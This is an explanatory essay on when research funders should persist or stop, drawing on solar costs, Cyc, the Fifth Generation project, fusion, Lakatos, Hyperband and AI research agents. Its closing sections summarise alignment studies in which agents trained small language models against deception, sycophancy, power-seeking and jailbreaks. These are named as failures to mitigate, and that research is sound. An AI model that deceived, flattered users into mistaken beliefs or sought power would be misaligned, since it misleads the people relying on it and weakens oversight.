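In 1954 Daryl Chapin, Calvin Fuller and Gerald Pearson at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, demonstrated a silicon cell that converted about 6% of the sunlight falling on it into electricity. Earlier selenium cells had converted less than 1%. But two years later Chapin calculated that enough silicon cells to power an ordinary house would cost about $1.43 million.

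Satellite builders became the first important customers for solar cells, because they had few alternatives and cared little about price. The American satellite Vanguard 1, launched in 1958, carried one transmitter powered by a battery and another powered by solar cells. The battery lasted only weeks, while the solar-powered transmitter worked until 1964. Taxpayers were therefore buying cells that already worked, whether or not solar power ever became cheap on Earth. In the 1970s, cells also began to pay for themselves on remote equipment such as navigation buoys and offshore platforms, where replacing batteries was expensive. Exxon financed one of the early companies in this market.

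Governments then paid for uses where solar could not yet compete. Japan started a research programme in 1974, after the oil crisis, and from 1994 subsidised panels on houses, at first covering about half the cost. Germany passed a law in 2000 that guaranteed owners a high fixed price for solar electricity for 20 years. Other electricity customers paid the difference between that price and the market price, which eventually totalled well over €100 billion. Chinese companies built factories largely to supply the German market, with help from local governments and state banks. When European demand weakened, China introduced its own guaranteed price in 2011.

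In *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) compiled figures for a typical solar panel, or module, at three dates. Costs are in 2015 dollars.

| Year | Cost per watt | Efficiency | Typical factory's yearly output | Silicon thickness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | $29.07 | 8% | 1 megawatt | 0.50 mm |
| 2001 | $4.08 | 13% | 13 megawatts | 0.30 mm |
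| 2012 | $1.08 | 15.2% | 1,000 megawatts | 0.18 mm |

By September 2026, panels cost about 11 cents a watt in China and 30 cents in the United States, according to *Solar Panel Prices 2026* (Fazal, 2026). American prices passed 40 cents after new tariff rules (*US module prices reach over $0.40/W after Section 232 rules*, 2026), even though factories worldwide could make more panels than buyers wanted. Much of the remaining difference between countries comes from trade policy.

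### The learning curve

A learning curve, or experience curve, relates the cost of a product to the total amount that manufacturers have ever made. The aircraft engineer Theodore Wright described the pattern in 1936. *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) gives the usual form, in which cost c is proportional to cumulative output z raised to a negative power:

c = c₀ · (z / z₀)^(−α)

Here c₀ and z₀ are the initial cost and cumulative output. Each doubling of z multiplies the cost by 2^(−α), so the cost falls by a fraction 1 − 2^(−α), called the "learning rate". This rate has been about 20% for solar panels since the 1970s, so α is about 0.32.

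If each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost of solar panels by 20%, ten doublings reduce it to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the original, and twenty reduce it to 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. But cumulative production must grow about a thousandfold for ten doublings and about a millionfold for twenty. Each doubling requires as many new panels as were made before it, so half of all the panels needed to reach a given price are made during the last doubling.

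This makes waiting expensive. Suppose manufacturers have made one megawatt of panels, the cost is now $30 a watt, and ordinary buyers will pay only $3. With a 20% learning rate, cumulative output has to reach about 1,280 megawatts before the cost falls to $3. Making those additional panels would cost about $5.6 billion in total, but ordinary buyers would pay only $3.8 billion for them, so someone has to cover the other $1.8 billion. A pilot plant that made one more megawatt would lower the cost only to $24 a watt, which would look like a failure to anyone who needs $3.

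The curve is a pattern in past data and may not continue. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) argues that the early examples suggesting a standard 20% rate almost certainly reflect a biased sample. Products that never got cheaper attract less study. Nuclear power stations became more expensive in several countries as builders gained experience. Solar costs have recently fallen faster than the 20% rate predicts. World capacity grew roughly thirtyfold between 2012 and 2026, or about five doublings, which at that rate should have cut the cost to a third of its 2012 level. The Chinese price is nearer a tenth, though this is probably due in part to oversupply.

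"Learning" is also a misleading name. Kavlak and colleagues used an equation for the cost of a panel to work out how much each change had contributed to its fall. Higher efficiency accounted for 23% of the fall between 1980 and 2012. Better yields, meaning fewer faulty wafers and panels, accounted for only 7%, and were the only improvement they credited mainly to practice on the factory floor. Research was the largest cause overall, but bigger factories became very important after 2001. In their model, the growth of the typical factory from 2001 to 2012 cut the cost of labour, power and equipment per panel by more than 60%.

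So laboratories could do a good deal for solar, which makes the contrast with mRNA less clear than it seems. But much of the research took place inside companies, which had a reason to do it only because governments had created a market. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that policies to expand the market caused about 60% of the fall in cost, assuming that half the benefit of research came from private work. If private research had achieved nothing, the figure would still be about a third. Martin Green, a leading solar-cell researcher, objects in *How Did Solar Cells Get So Cheap?* (2019) that such accounting misses the chance meetings of people and events without which solar would probably still be expensive. An equation for the cost of a panel leaves out, for example, the fact that Green's former student Shi Zhengrong founded Suntech, an early giant of the Chinese industry.

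### How a funder could have judged each one

In 1995, a funder looking at mRNA would have found good results in animals and a serious obstacle, the immune reaction. The lack of a medicine between 1990 and 2005 was little evidence of what mRNA could do once that reaction was under control. It was better evidence of how hard the reaction would be to control, but still weak because so few people were working on the problem. A small investment was the sensible choice. Funding several laboratories to work on the immune reaction for ten years would have cost a tiny fraction of what governments later spent on doses, and the loss would have been minor if they had all failed.

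A small investment in solar cells would have achieved little on its own, but funders could see after each round of purchases whether costs were still falling. Customers who needed power in space and at sea also helped pay for solar while it was still expensive. The price record was better evidence than mRNA's backers had for most of the 1990s. Fusion power has no such record yet, because nobody sells electricity from it.

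Even a good indicator can mislead for a few years. Solar companies ran short of purified silicon between 2005 and 2008, and its price surged. They had relied largely on material that chip makers rejected, and silicon producers needed time to build more plants. A funder with a strict rule to stop when panels stopped getting cheaper might have quit in 2007, just before the price collapsed. But the cause of the delay was visible at the time, and more plants could fix it.

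The collapse also ruined some patient investors. The American company Solyndra made tube-shaped panels without silicon, which seemed clever while silicon was expensive. It went bankrupt in 2011 after receiving a federal loan guarantee of $535 million. Its panels worked and might well have become cheaper with more production, but ordinary silicon panels were already many doublings ahead in cumulative production and were getting cheaper too.

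## The case for stopping: Cyc, the Fifth Generation project and fusion power

Some programmes have kept people and money for decades without delivering what they promised. People who favour stopping early think such programmes are far more common than the famous successes suggest, and they worry most about what else the same people could have done. Cyc, a project to give computers common sense by writing it out as millions of rules, took about $200 million and 2,000 person-years, roughly the careers of fifty researchers. The CIFAR programme that helped revive neural network research cost about $10 million. The comparison is a little unfair, because much of Cyc's money came from companies and government agencies that wanted working software and might not have paid for basic research, but most of the researchers' time could still have gone into other work.

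### Survivors and sunk costs

People write about neural networks, mRNA and solar cells in large part because they all worked in the end. Judging a practice by the cases that survived, because the others have been forgotten, is called survivorship bias. Suppose 100 teams each spend twenty years on an idea that most of their colleagues have given up, and five turn out to be right. If historians write about four of those five and only five of the other 95, a reader will find four successes in nine stories and conclude that persistence works almost half the time, when the true rate is one in twenty.

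Advocates of stopping also choose their examples selectively. Cyc and the Fifth Generation project are famous because they fell so far short of their aims. Neither a list of expensive failures nor a list of Nobel prizes can show how often persistence succeeds. To measure the rate, somebody would have to list unfashionable research directions now and check on all of them in thirty years.

A sunk cost is money or effort that nobody can get back, so it should not affect the decision to go on, but it often does. In 1976 the psychologist Barry Staw asked business students to allocate research and development money in an imaginary company. Some students first chose which of two divisions to support, learned that it had done badly, and then divided another $20 million between the two. They gave the failing division about $13 million on average. Students who learned that somebody else had made the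 bad choice gave it about $9 million.

Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer reported a similar result in 1985. They asked people whether a company should spend the last $1 million of its budget on a plane invisible to radar, when a rival had just brought out a better one. When the company had already spent $9 million on the plane, 41 of 48 people said yes. When the plane was only an employee's suggestion, 10 of 60 said yes.

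These companies were made up, and a real project leader who wants to continue may know something that outsiders don't. But the people who understand a direction best are usually those who have worked on it longest, so their confidence is weaker evidence than it seems. Staw's result suggests leaving the decision to someone who did not start the project, though that person may be biased toward stopping, since a new manager gets little credit for a predecessor's success.

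### Cyc

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist, became known in the 1970s for AM, a program that started with simple ideas about sets and used rules of thumb to propose new mathematical concepts. Its successor, Eurisko, won tournaments of a space-battle game with fleets that human players had not thought of. Both programs did well at first but then stopped producing new ideas. In WIRED's *CYC-O* (1994), Lenat recalled noticing in about 1983 that almost every branch of AI had stalled for the same reason, a lack of common sense.

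Lenat began Cyc in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium that American companies had set up partly in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project. The staff wrote facts and rules in a formal language that a program could reason with, for example that nobody can be in two places at once. They expected to do most of this by hand only until Cyc had enough knowledge to learn the rest from ordinary text and eventually run its own experiments. Lenat compared the early manual work to priming a pump, according to an essay by Yuxi Liu that Tsai (2025) excerpts in *Obituary for Cyc*.

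In 1986 Lenat estimated that about 250,000 rules would be enough. Cyc had about a million by 1994, 24.5 million by 2017 and about 30 million in the end. Those numbers measure how much work people put in, not what Cyc could do. If its ability had been rising, the staff should have needed less time to add each new subject, or Cyc should have learned a growing share of its knowledge by reading. Its scores on public tests of common sense should also have improved. Cycorp, the company that took over the project in the 1990s, published little that would let outsiders check any of this. In *Cyc*, Liu finds no evidence of general intelligence after forty years and partly blames the company's secrecy.

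Cyc found customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes plans to use it to pick out suitable patients and explain each choice. It had also spotted a possible case of insider dealing by inferring that two people knew each other from an organisational chart that showed they had once sat side by side. But thirty-two years after the project began, staff were still interviewing experts and going through documents to load in the knowledge for each new job.

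A defender could argue that 30 million rules were too few, and no result at 30 million can refute that, but a defender could have said the same at 250,000 and at one million. Meanwhile, language models, which are neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text, picked up much of the everyday knowledge that Cyc's staff had been writing out. Shortly before his death in 2023, Lenat was arguing that such models would be more trustworthy if combined with reasoning like Cyc's. He may have been right, but that would give Cyc a much smaller role than the one he had planned for it in 1984.

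Researchers can return to an idea after they stop working on it. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023)*, Wolfram (2023) wonders whether AM's rules of thumb, by then more than forty years old, might still be worth pursuing. An idea that fits into a paper is fairly easy to drop and resume later, because the paper preserves it. Resuming is much harder when the work depends on a large machine or on people with rare skills, because teams break up and forget what they knew.

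### The Fifth Generation project

The Japanese government launched the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in 1982 to build computers that would reason with knowledge. *Aim of the Project*, by ICOT, the institute that ran the project, puts logical inference at the centre of the plan, with logic programming as the basic language. In logic programming, the programmer enters facts and rules, and the computer works out how to use them. For example, if the programmer enters that Ann is Bob's parent and Bob is Carl's parent, along with a rule defining a grandparent, the computer can work out that Ann is Carl's grandparent.

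The project cost ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) and employed around 100 young engineers, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). They first built a workstation with special hardware for running logic programs one step at a time. Then they built several parallel machines, the largest with 512 processors, along with a parallel language called KL1 and an operating system written in it. A theorem-proving program on one of these machines settled some open questions in algebra.

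The engineers therefore delivered much of the hardware they had planned. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised them for showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing both machines and software, and for the enormous gains from running processors in parallel. Wolfgang Bibel worked in automated reasoning. Evan Tick, who wrote another evaluation that month (Tick, 1992, *ICOT Evaluation Report*), studied the performance of parallel logic programs and had spent a year at the institute on a visitor's grant. Both were well qualified to judge whether these were good logic machines, but a buyer would also have compared them with ordinary computers.

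The Fifth Generation project lost what Hooker calls the hardware lottery. Ordinary processors sold in huge numbers, and the sales paid for faster models every year or two. In the late 1980s their speed grew by roughly 50% a year. At that rate, a special machine designed to be five times as fast as current ordinary computers would only match new ones after four years of development, because 1.5⁴ is about 5.1. Two years later it would be less than half as fast as a new ordinary computer, unless somebody paid for a new design. Better compilers, which translate programs into a processor's own instructions, also helped ordinary computers run logic programs quickly.

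Running hundreds of processors together might have kept the special machines ahead for longer, but to make this possible, KL1 gave up the automatic search through alternatives that had attracted many AI programmers to logic programming. Someone also still had to write the knowledge for the machines to reason with, the same work that kept Cyc's staff busy for decades.

Unlike Cyc, the project had an end date. The government extended the last stage to four years and then paid for a two-year follow-on from April 1993, according to KubeDojo's *The Japanese Threat*. The follow-on produced software for running KL1 on ordinary Unix computers, so the language no longer needed its own hardware. The institute gave its software away and closed in March 1995.

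### Fusion power

Nuclear fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy, as in the sun. Physicists have been trying to generate electricity from it since the early 1950s, and nobody sells any yet. Fusion research has gone on for longer than Cyc, but for most of that time researchers have had a public measure of how close they are to their goal.

The easiest fusion reaction to use joins deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. It produces a neutron, which escapes with about four-fifths of the energy, and a helium nucleus, which stays behind and heats the rest of the fuel. If this heating replaces the heat the fuel loses, the fuel keeps burning without outside heating.

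Let n be the number of fuel nuclei per cubic metre and T their temperature, in units of energy. The confinement time τ is the heat in the fuel divided by the rate at which it leaks away. The nuclei and their electrons together hold heat of 3nT per cubic metre, so they lose 3nT/τ every second. With equal amounts of deuterium and tritium, the helium supplies (n²/4)⟨σv⟩E, where ⟨σv⟩ measures how readily the nuclei react at that temperature and E is the energy of one helium nucleus. The heating balances the loss when

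nτ = 12T / (⟨σv⟩E)

Between about 100 and 200 million degrees, ⟨σv⟩ rises roughly as T². Multiplying both sides by T therefore makes the right-hand side nearly constant, and the condition becomes

nTτ ≥ about 3 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³

One keV is about 12 million degrees. The left-hand side is the *triple product*. A machine with a short confinement time can compensate with a very high density, so the triple product can roughly compare quite different designs.

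Tokamaks, doughnut-shaped machines that hold hot fuel in place with magnets, raised the triple product more than ten-thousandfold between the late 1960s and the late 1990s. A Japanese tokamak reached about half the required value in 1996. Progress on this measure then largely stalled, mainly because the next step needed a much larger machine or much stronger magnets.

The US government stopped funding MIT's Alcator C-Mod tokamak while it was still breaking records. On its last day, 30 September 2016, the team reached the highest plasma pressure any tokamak had achieved. Pressure is essentially density times temperature, which are two of the three factors in the triple product. Graziano (2026), in *How the Alcator C-Mod tokamak blazed the CFS trail to fusion power*, credits that run with helping to prepare the way for Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), a company that MIT researchers founded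 two years later. This line of research continued after the machine closed, but it might have ended if private investors had been less interested.

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California relies on density instead of long confinement. Its 192 laser beams heat the inside of a small metal can, and the resulting X-rays crush a pellet of fuel, which burns for less than a billionth of a second. NIF's scientists aimed for ignition by 2012 and missed badly, although their computer models had predicted success. In December 2022, the fuel released more energy than the lasers delivered for the first time.

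| NIF shot | Laser energy (megajoules) | Fusion energy (megajoules) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| December 2022 | 2.05 | 3.15 | 1.5 |
| February 2024 | 2.2 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| April 2025 | 2.08 | 8.6 | 4.1 |

The April 2025 shot retested a design that had previously produced only 5 megajoules. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), which runs NIF, attributes the improvement to a better-made target and better delivery of the laser energy. Anyone who judged the design by the earlier shot would have greatly underrated it. The record still stood in March 2026, when Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) reported in its account of a users' meeting that ignition had been repeated several times.

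NIF is a long way from a power station. Its lasers draw roughly 300 megajoules of electricity for each shot, and even the record shot returned only about 3% of that as heat. A power station would also have to fire several times a second. *National Ignition Facility Update* (Brunton, 2026) reports that damage to the optics had forced a temporary limit on the laser energy. In April 2026 the NNSA, the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, approved an upgrade to more powerful lasers, but it wants them for weapons research (NNSA, 2026).

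ITER, a giant tokamak that an international partnership is building in southern France, should produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating. The partners originally hoped to switch it on in 2016. Under the schedule they proposed in 2024, research starts in 2034 and deuterium-tritium operation in 2039. Feore (2026) reports in *Brussels bets on fusion power* that the estimated cost of Europe's share has risen by €4.2 billion to €25.8 billion.

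Assembly has recently gone better. According to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026), workers installed the sixth of the reactor vessel's nine modules in July 2026, almost six months ahead of the revised schedule. They installed the seventh in late November, and the last two should follow by the middle of 2027, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026).

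Private companies promise electricity much sooner. CFS, which is building a compact tokamak called SPARC with much stronger magnets, raised another $1 billion in July 2026 (Proctor, 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*). Helion, a company in Washington State, raised $465 million in June at a valuation of $15.5 billion (Proctor, 2026, *Helion Announces $465-Million Funding Round to Support Fusion Energy*). Helion has said it will supply Microsoft with electricity by 2028, but *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (TechSpot, 2026) is sceptical. By September Helion was quietly hedging on the date, according to Neuhauser (2026) in *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy*.

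Supporters of fusion often reply that progress should be judged by money spent rather than years elapsed. In 1976 American planners set out five levels of spending and expected the lowest never to lead to a working reactor. Actual spending later fell below even that. The planners made this prediction before the shortfall, so it deserves some weight, although they worked for the agency that would have received the money. Fusion may also have become less valuable in the meantime. Fusion power stations could run at night, but they would have to compete with solar panels that are now very cheap.

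### Lakatos and Feyerabend

The philosopher Imre Lakatos tried to separate research directions in temporary trouble from those that have gone bad. He called a series of theories with the same core claims a "research programme". When a prediction fails, scientists usually keep the core and change some assumption around it, which Lakatos thought was often reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) gives the example of Copernicus, who held that the earth moves round the sun. If so, the nearest stars should seem to shift slightly during the year. Astronomers' instruments were not good enough to detect this shift for nearly three centuries, until 1838.

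Lakatos called a research programme *progressive* if each new version predicts something surprising that rival programmes do not, and some of these predictions come true. He called it *degenerating* if it makes no such predictions or they keep failing, so that its supporters spend their time explaining away contrary evidence.

Paul Feyerabend objected in an essay for *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (Lakatos and Musgrave, eds., 1970) that this standard has practical force only if it comes with a time limit, because what looks like degeneration may be the start of a much longer advance. But he thought any limit was open to the question "If you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" Lakatos had made the same complaint about stricter philosophers, who wanted to reject a theory as soon as a prediction failed.

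Lakatos replied that he was appraising research programmes, not giving advice. Scientists could stay with a degenerating programme as long as they were honest about its record. For Feyerabend, a standard for judging programmes was hardly different from no standard if it never required anyone to abandon one. *Musgrave's "Appraisals and Advice"* (2022) examines Alan Musgrave's argument that a theory of scientific method should give advice. Musgrave also co-wrote the encyclopedia entry on Lakatos, which still calls Feyerabend's dilemma an open problem.

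Peter Urbach, a follower of Lakatos, made an embarrassing judgement in 1974. With Lakatos's encouragement, he concluded that environmental explanations of differences between groups' IQ scores were degenerating compared with hereditary ones. Thirteen years later James Flynn showed that children and grandchildren were scoring far higher than earlier generations of the same populations, which heredity could not explain. Money can have the opposite effect and make a weak programme look successful. Lakatos admitted in *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* that brilliant scholars with rich backers might push "any fantastic programme ahead". Steady results from a lavishly funded programme should therefore count for less than the same results from a poorly funded one.

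A funder can answer Feyerabend by putting a price on waiting. Let P again be the chance that a direction works, given its silence so far, and T the average wait if it does. One more year brings success with a probability of about P/T. If success is worth V and the year costs c, paying for that year makes sense only while

P · V / T > c

The left-hand side shrinks with every year that passes without success, because P falls. In the earlier example, the chance of success was 20% at the start and the average wait was 15 years. If success would be worth 150 years of funding, the funder should stop when P reaches 10%, after about 12 years. If success would be worth 300 years of funding, the funder should stop when P reaches 5%, after about 23 years. But if spending the money elsewhere would produce twice its value, c doubles, and a success worth 150 years of funding isn't worth pursuing at all.

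People will still disagree about V and T, so this does not settle every case, but it weakens the common argument that a direction needs more time. If T is larger, years without success are weaker evidence against the direction, but each further year is also less likely to bring success. With an average wait of 30 years instead of 15, the smaller prize would not have been worth pursuing even at the normal cost.

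### What an observer could have known midway

Lakatos was writing about theories, but all three programmes aimed to build something. For such programmes, the nearest equivalent of a surprising prediction is a milestone that supporters name in advance and that rival approaches would not reach.

Cyc had a clear milestone, because Lenat expected machine reading to take over from hand-written rules in the mid-1990s. It did not, although Cyc by then had four times as many rules as he had estimated in 1986 that it would need. When the Stanford computer scientist Vaughan Pratt visited in 1994 with a list of everyday questions, Cyc could answer few of those he tried. By about 2000, a funder had good reason to stop paying for general intelligence and pay only for software that was already useful, even though none of this proved that Cyc would never work. Outsiders would have had more trouble judging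 this, since they could rarely test the system.

The Fifth Generation project would have looked healthy in a 1988 review against its own targets, because its engineers had working machines and were demonstrating parallel inference. The problem was how fast ordinary workstations were improving, which an observer could have seen from public figures. Lakatos's insistence on comparing a programme with its rivals would have helped here. It would have been harder to predict how the parallel machines would fare, since many computer scientists at the time expected single processors to reach their limits soon.

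The verdict on fusion depends on which predictions count. Predictions of when it would supply commercial electricity have failed repeatedly since the 1950s, and judged on those alone the programme is degenerating. Judged on the triple product, it was clearly progressive in 1990. By 2012, tokamaks had stalled, ITER was years late and NIF had fallen short of ignition, so an observer could reasonably have called the programme degenerating on both measures. NIF achieved ignition ten years later. Even a reactor that passes every physical test might produce electricity that nobody wants to buy.

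SPARC offers a fairly clean test of part of the question. *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026) gives the company's reasons for expecting SPARC to produce more fusion energy than goes into heating the plasma, which no tokamak has yet done. CFS predicted this publicly before running the machine, so a clear miss should lower an investor's estimate, even if the company has a good explanation. A success would still leave the price of the electricity unknown.

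## The case for breadth: many cheap attempts in parallel

Advocates of breadth would spend the money for a project like Cyc or ITER on many small attempts instead. Their best argument is that a small test doesn't have to be reliable if it is cheap enough to repeat, or if there are plenty of other ideas to try.

### What more probes can fix

If each probe misses a working idea with probability b, k independent probes all miss it with probability bᵏ, so even poor probes can be useful if there are enough of them. Ten independent probes that each miss a working idea 80% of the time will all miss it only about 11% of the time.

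This leaves out threshold errors. Let t be the share of working ideas that no small probe can detect. The chance of missing a working idea is then

miss rate = t + (1 − t) · bᵏ

If t is 0.3, b is 0.5 and k is 5, the miss rate is about 32%. More probes cannot bring it below 30%, so a sixth probe is hardly worth running.

A funder may be able to accept missing 30% of working ideas if another idea would do the same job. Suppose each idea has a 2% chance of working, a small probe costs one unit, and a full test costs ten units and always detects a working idea. Suppose also that 30% of working ideas can be detected only by the full test, and that a single probe detects each of the others half the time. With 100 units, a funder can fully test ten ideas and have an 18% chance of finding at least one that works, or probe 100 ideas once each and have a 50% chance. Probing more ideas gives the better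 chance until about 80% of working ideas need the full test.

False positives narrow the gap a little. If 5% of the bad ideas pass their probe, fully testing them takes about 50 more units. The patient funder could spend that on five more full tests, but would still have only a 26% chance of a success. The bigger weakness is the assumption that any success will do. That is reasonable for someone who wants a better way to train a network, but a doctor looking for the cause of ulcers needs one particular idea.

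### Successive halving and the slow starter

Machine-learning researchers face a small version of this choice whenever they train a model. They first have to pick its hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate (the size of the adjustment at each training step). Training a model fully with every combination takes a lot of computation, but its score partway through is only a rough guide to its final score.

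Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, proposed using a method called successive halving, which Karnin and colleagues had published in 2013 for a related problem. The original version drops the worse half of the candidates in each round. A common variant keeps the best third. With 81 candidates, it works like this:

1. Train all 81 for one pass through the data and keep the best 27.
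2. Train those up to three passes and keep the best 9.
3. Train those up to nine passes and keep the best 3.
4. Train those up to 27 passes and keep the best one.
5. Train the winner up to 81 passes.

Each round takes at most 81 passes, so the whole procedure takes at most 405. Training every candidate fully would take 6,561. But the method can easily throw away the best candidate if it starts slowly. Here is an invented example:

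| Passes through the data | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of a typical candidate | 12% | 9% | 7% | 6% | 6% |
| Error of a slow starter | 40% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 2% |

The slow starter would finish with a third of the usual error, but the procedure eliminates it after the first pass and would do so again if repeated.

Jamieson and Talwalkar worked out when an early comparison is safe. Two candidates are certain to be in the right order once each candidate's current error differs from its final error by less than half the gap between the two final errors. In the example, the final errors are four points apart, so each candidate must be within two points of its own. The slow starter gets there only after more than 27 passes. In practice, nobody knows the final errors or how quickly each candidate will approach its own, and Jamieson and Talwalkar point out that without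 this knowledge one can never rule out any candidate as the best. Feyerabend made much the same objection to time limits on research programmes. In experiments, Jamieson and Talwalkar's method still typically matched the accuracy of standard approaches about ten times faster.

### How Hyperband hedges

Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016), in *Hyperband*, dealt with slow starters by running several versions of successive halving, some much more patient than others. With a maximum of 81 passes, their method has five schedules:

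| Candidates at the start | Passes before the first cut | Candidates that get all 81 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 81 | 1 | 1 |
| 27 | 3 | 1 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 6 | 27 | 2 |
| 5 | no cut | 5 |

Hyperband takes roughly five times as much work as a single schedule. The slow starter in the example would survive in either of its last two schedules, which together have 11 candidates. Hyperband draws candidates at random, so if one in ten is a slow starter, the chance that those 11 include at least one is 69%. If only one in a hundred is, the chance falls to about 10%. Hyperband is therefore a good way to avoid rejecting slow starters when they are fairly common, but it would probably miss a rare one.

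Li and colleagues tried each schedule separately on a network that reads handwritten digits. The best one started with 27 candidates and made its first cut after three passes. Hyperband, which doesn't require choosing a schedule in advance, did almost as well. On two of three harder image tasks, repeating the most aggressive schedule beat every other method, and on the third it nearly tied for first. Hyperband was also more than 20 times faster on these tasks than random search, which trains every candidate fully. Candidates that improve slowly at first can't have mattered much on these tasks, which is good evidence for breadth.

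But no candidate gets more than the maximum, so an idea that needs 200 passes fails in all five schedules. Li and colleagues also describe a version that keeps raising the maximum. On the one image task where they tried it, this version did worse than ordinary Hyperband for the same total budget, because it also had to find a suitable maximum.

The same hedge would have suited the Perth laboratory with the 48-hour rule. If it had left one plate in ten in the incubator for a week, it might well have found the ulcer bacterium sooner.

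### AutoScientists and Autoresearch

In *AUTOSCIENTISTS*, Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) compared a team of nine AI research agents, called AutoScientists, with Andrej Karpathy's Autoresearch, in which a single agent tries one change after another. Both used the same underlying AI model. In the main comparison, the agents edited a program that trains a small language model. Each experiment took five minutes on one GPU and produced a score in bits per byte, which is roughly the number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower scores are better.

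| Measure | Autoresearch | AutoScientists |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments needed to get from 0.998 to about 0.978 | 65 | 34 |
| Best score after 50 experiments | 0.9790 | 0.9777 |
| Improvements found from an already tuned program | 0 in 100 experiments | 7 in 93 experiments |
| Average percentile on 24 biomedical tasks | 66.1 | 74.4 |

The percentiles rank the agents against people who entered public contests on the same tasks. Much of the team's advantage there came from nine drug-discovery tasks, where it averaged 64.5 compared with 46.2.

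The first two rows are weaker evidence than they look. Three separate runs of AutoScientists on the language-model task ended at 0.9777, 0.9780 and 0.9795, a range that includes Autoresearch's 0.9790. Autoresearch also reached 0.9773 after 83 experiments, which is level with AutoScientists given the random variation between runs. The comparison matched the number of experiments but not the cost of running the agents, which was higher for AutoScientists.

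The third row is more impressive. Starting from a program that AutoScientists had already improved, the single agent kept adjusting settings that were close to their best values. The team first succeeded by changing the order of a normalisation step, which the single agent never proposed in 100 attempts. The team eventually lowered the score from 0.9777 to 0.9730, although one of its seven improvements only recalibrated the starting score.

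Gao and colleagues tried teams of 2, 4, 9 and 14 agents on three tasks, and the largest team was never the best. On the language-model task, two agents did as well as nine, though nine working simultaneously would have finished in about 8 rounds instead of 26. When six agents worked with no contact, five found the same improvement within their first two experiments and used about a third of the budget on duplicates. The formula bᵏ assumes that probes are independent. Agents built on the same model are far from independent, so parallel learners need some way to coordinate.

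AutoScientists also has a written stopping rule. A direction with fewer than three experiments gets priority. After that, it moves down the queue if its average effect is smaller than the random variation between runs. Gao and colleagues balance this by requiring at least one of every two proposals to be bold, such as changing the model's size by 10% or more. But a bold idea still gets only five minutes of training, so one that needs an hour would look useless after three attempts.

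### Agents against 28 researchers

The best comparison with human researchers comes from AI safety. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents to work on ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received a score before trying again.

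The score was based on three to five public tests of the behaviour. An evaluation program calculated how much the method had closed the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one on each test, as a fraction of that gap, and then took the geometric mean of these fractions. The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product, so a method scored zero overall if it brought no improvement on even one of the tests. The program also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

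For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten problems. They had up to eight hours for each idea but could not revise it after seeing results. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours. On the four problems where at least one human idea passed the capability checks and scored above zero, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

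Anthropic, where much of the work took place, reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while the ideas of six researchers closed an average of 20%. This compares the best of about 150 attempts in each run with the average of a few single attempts. Anthropic puts the agents' advantage over the best human idea for deception at only 20%. That idea and the agents' winning method shared a core mechanism, training the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives to a neutral question. The agents' main advantage was probably that they could keep improving a good idea, which cheap attempts are supposed to make possible.

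It also helps to explain why human ideas made little difference as starting points. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from the researchers' proposals and 30 without them, and the results were similar. In one experiment, they gave five agents five different human ideas for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). At first, the agents' methods were as varied as if their attempts had been spread evenly over nearly four families of methods. Later in the run, they were only as varied as an even spread over about 1.3 families. Most of the attempts were therefore variations on one approach, so making many of them would not protect against that approach being wrong.

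Chen and colleagues tried to get more varied proposals for two problems by having an AI judge reject unsurprising ones. In a separate test of the model's behaviour in conversation, the resulting method was much better at preventing power-seeking than the method that won the ordinary search, but worse at preventing sycophancy. The ordinary search had therefore missed a better idea at least once.

### What these tasks have in common

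All these tasks give a numerical score within minutes or hours, and little is lost when an attempt fails. People had also built the tests beforehand and supplied a working model or program, so small improvements showed up in the score and agents could build on them. In an earlier project with similar advantages, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents how to train a strong model using only supervision from a weaker one. According to Anthropic, nine agents closed 97% of the gap to a model trained on correct answers, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. Open-ended questions without a score are harder for agents.

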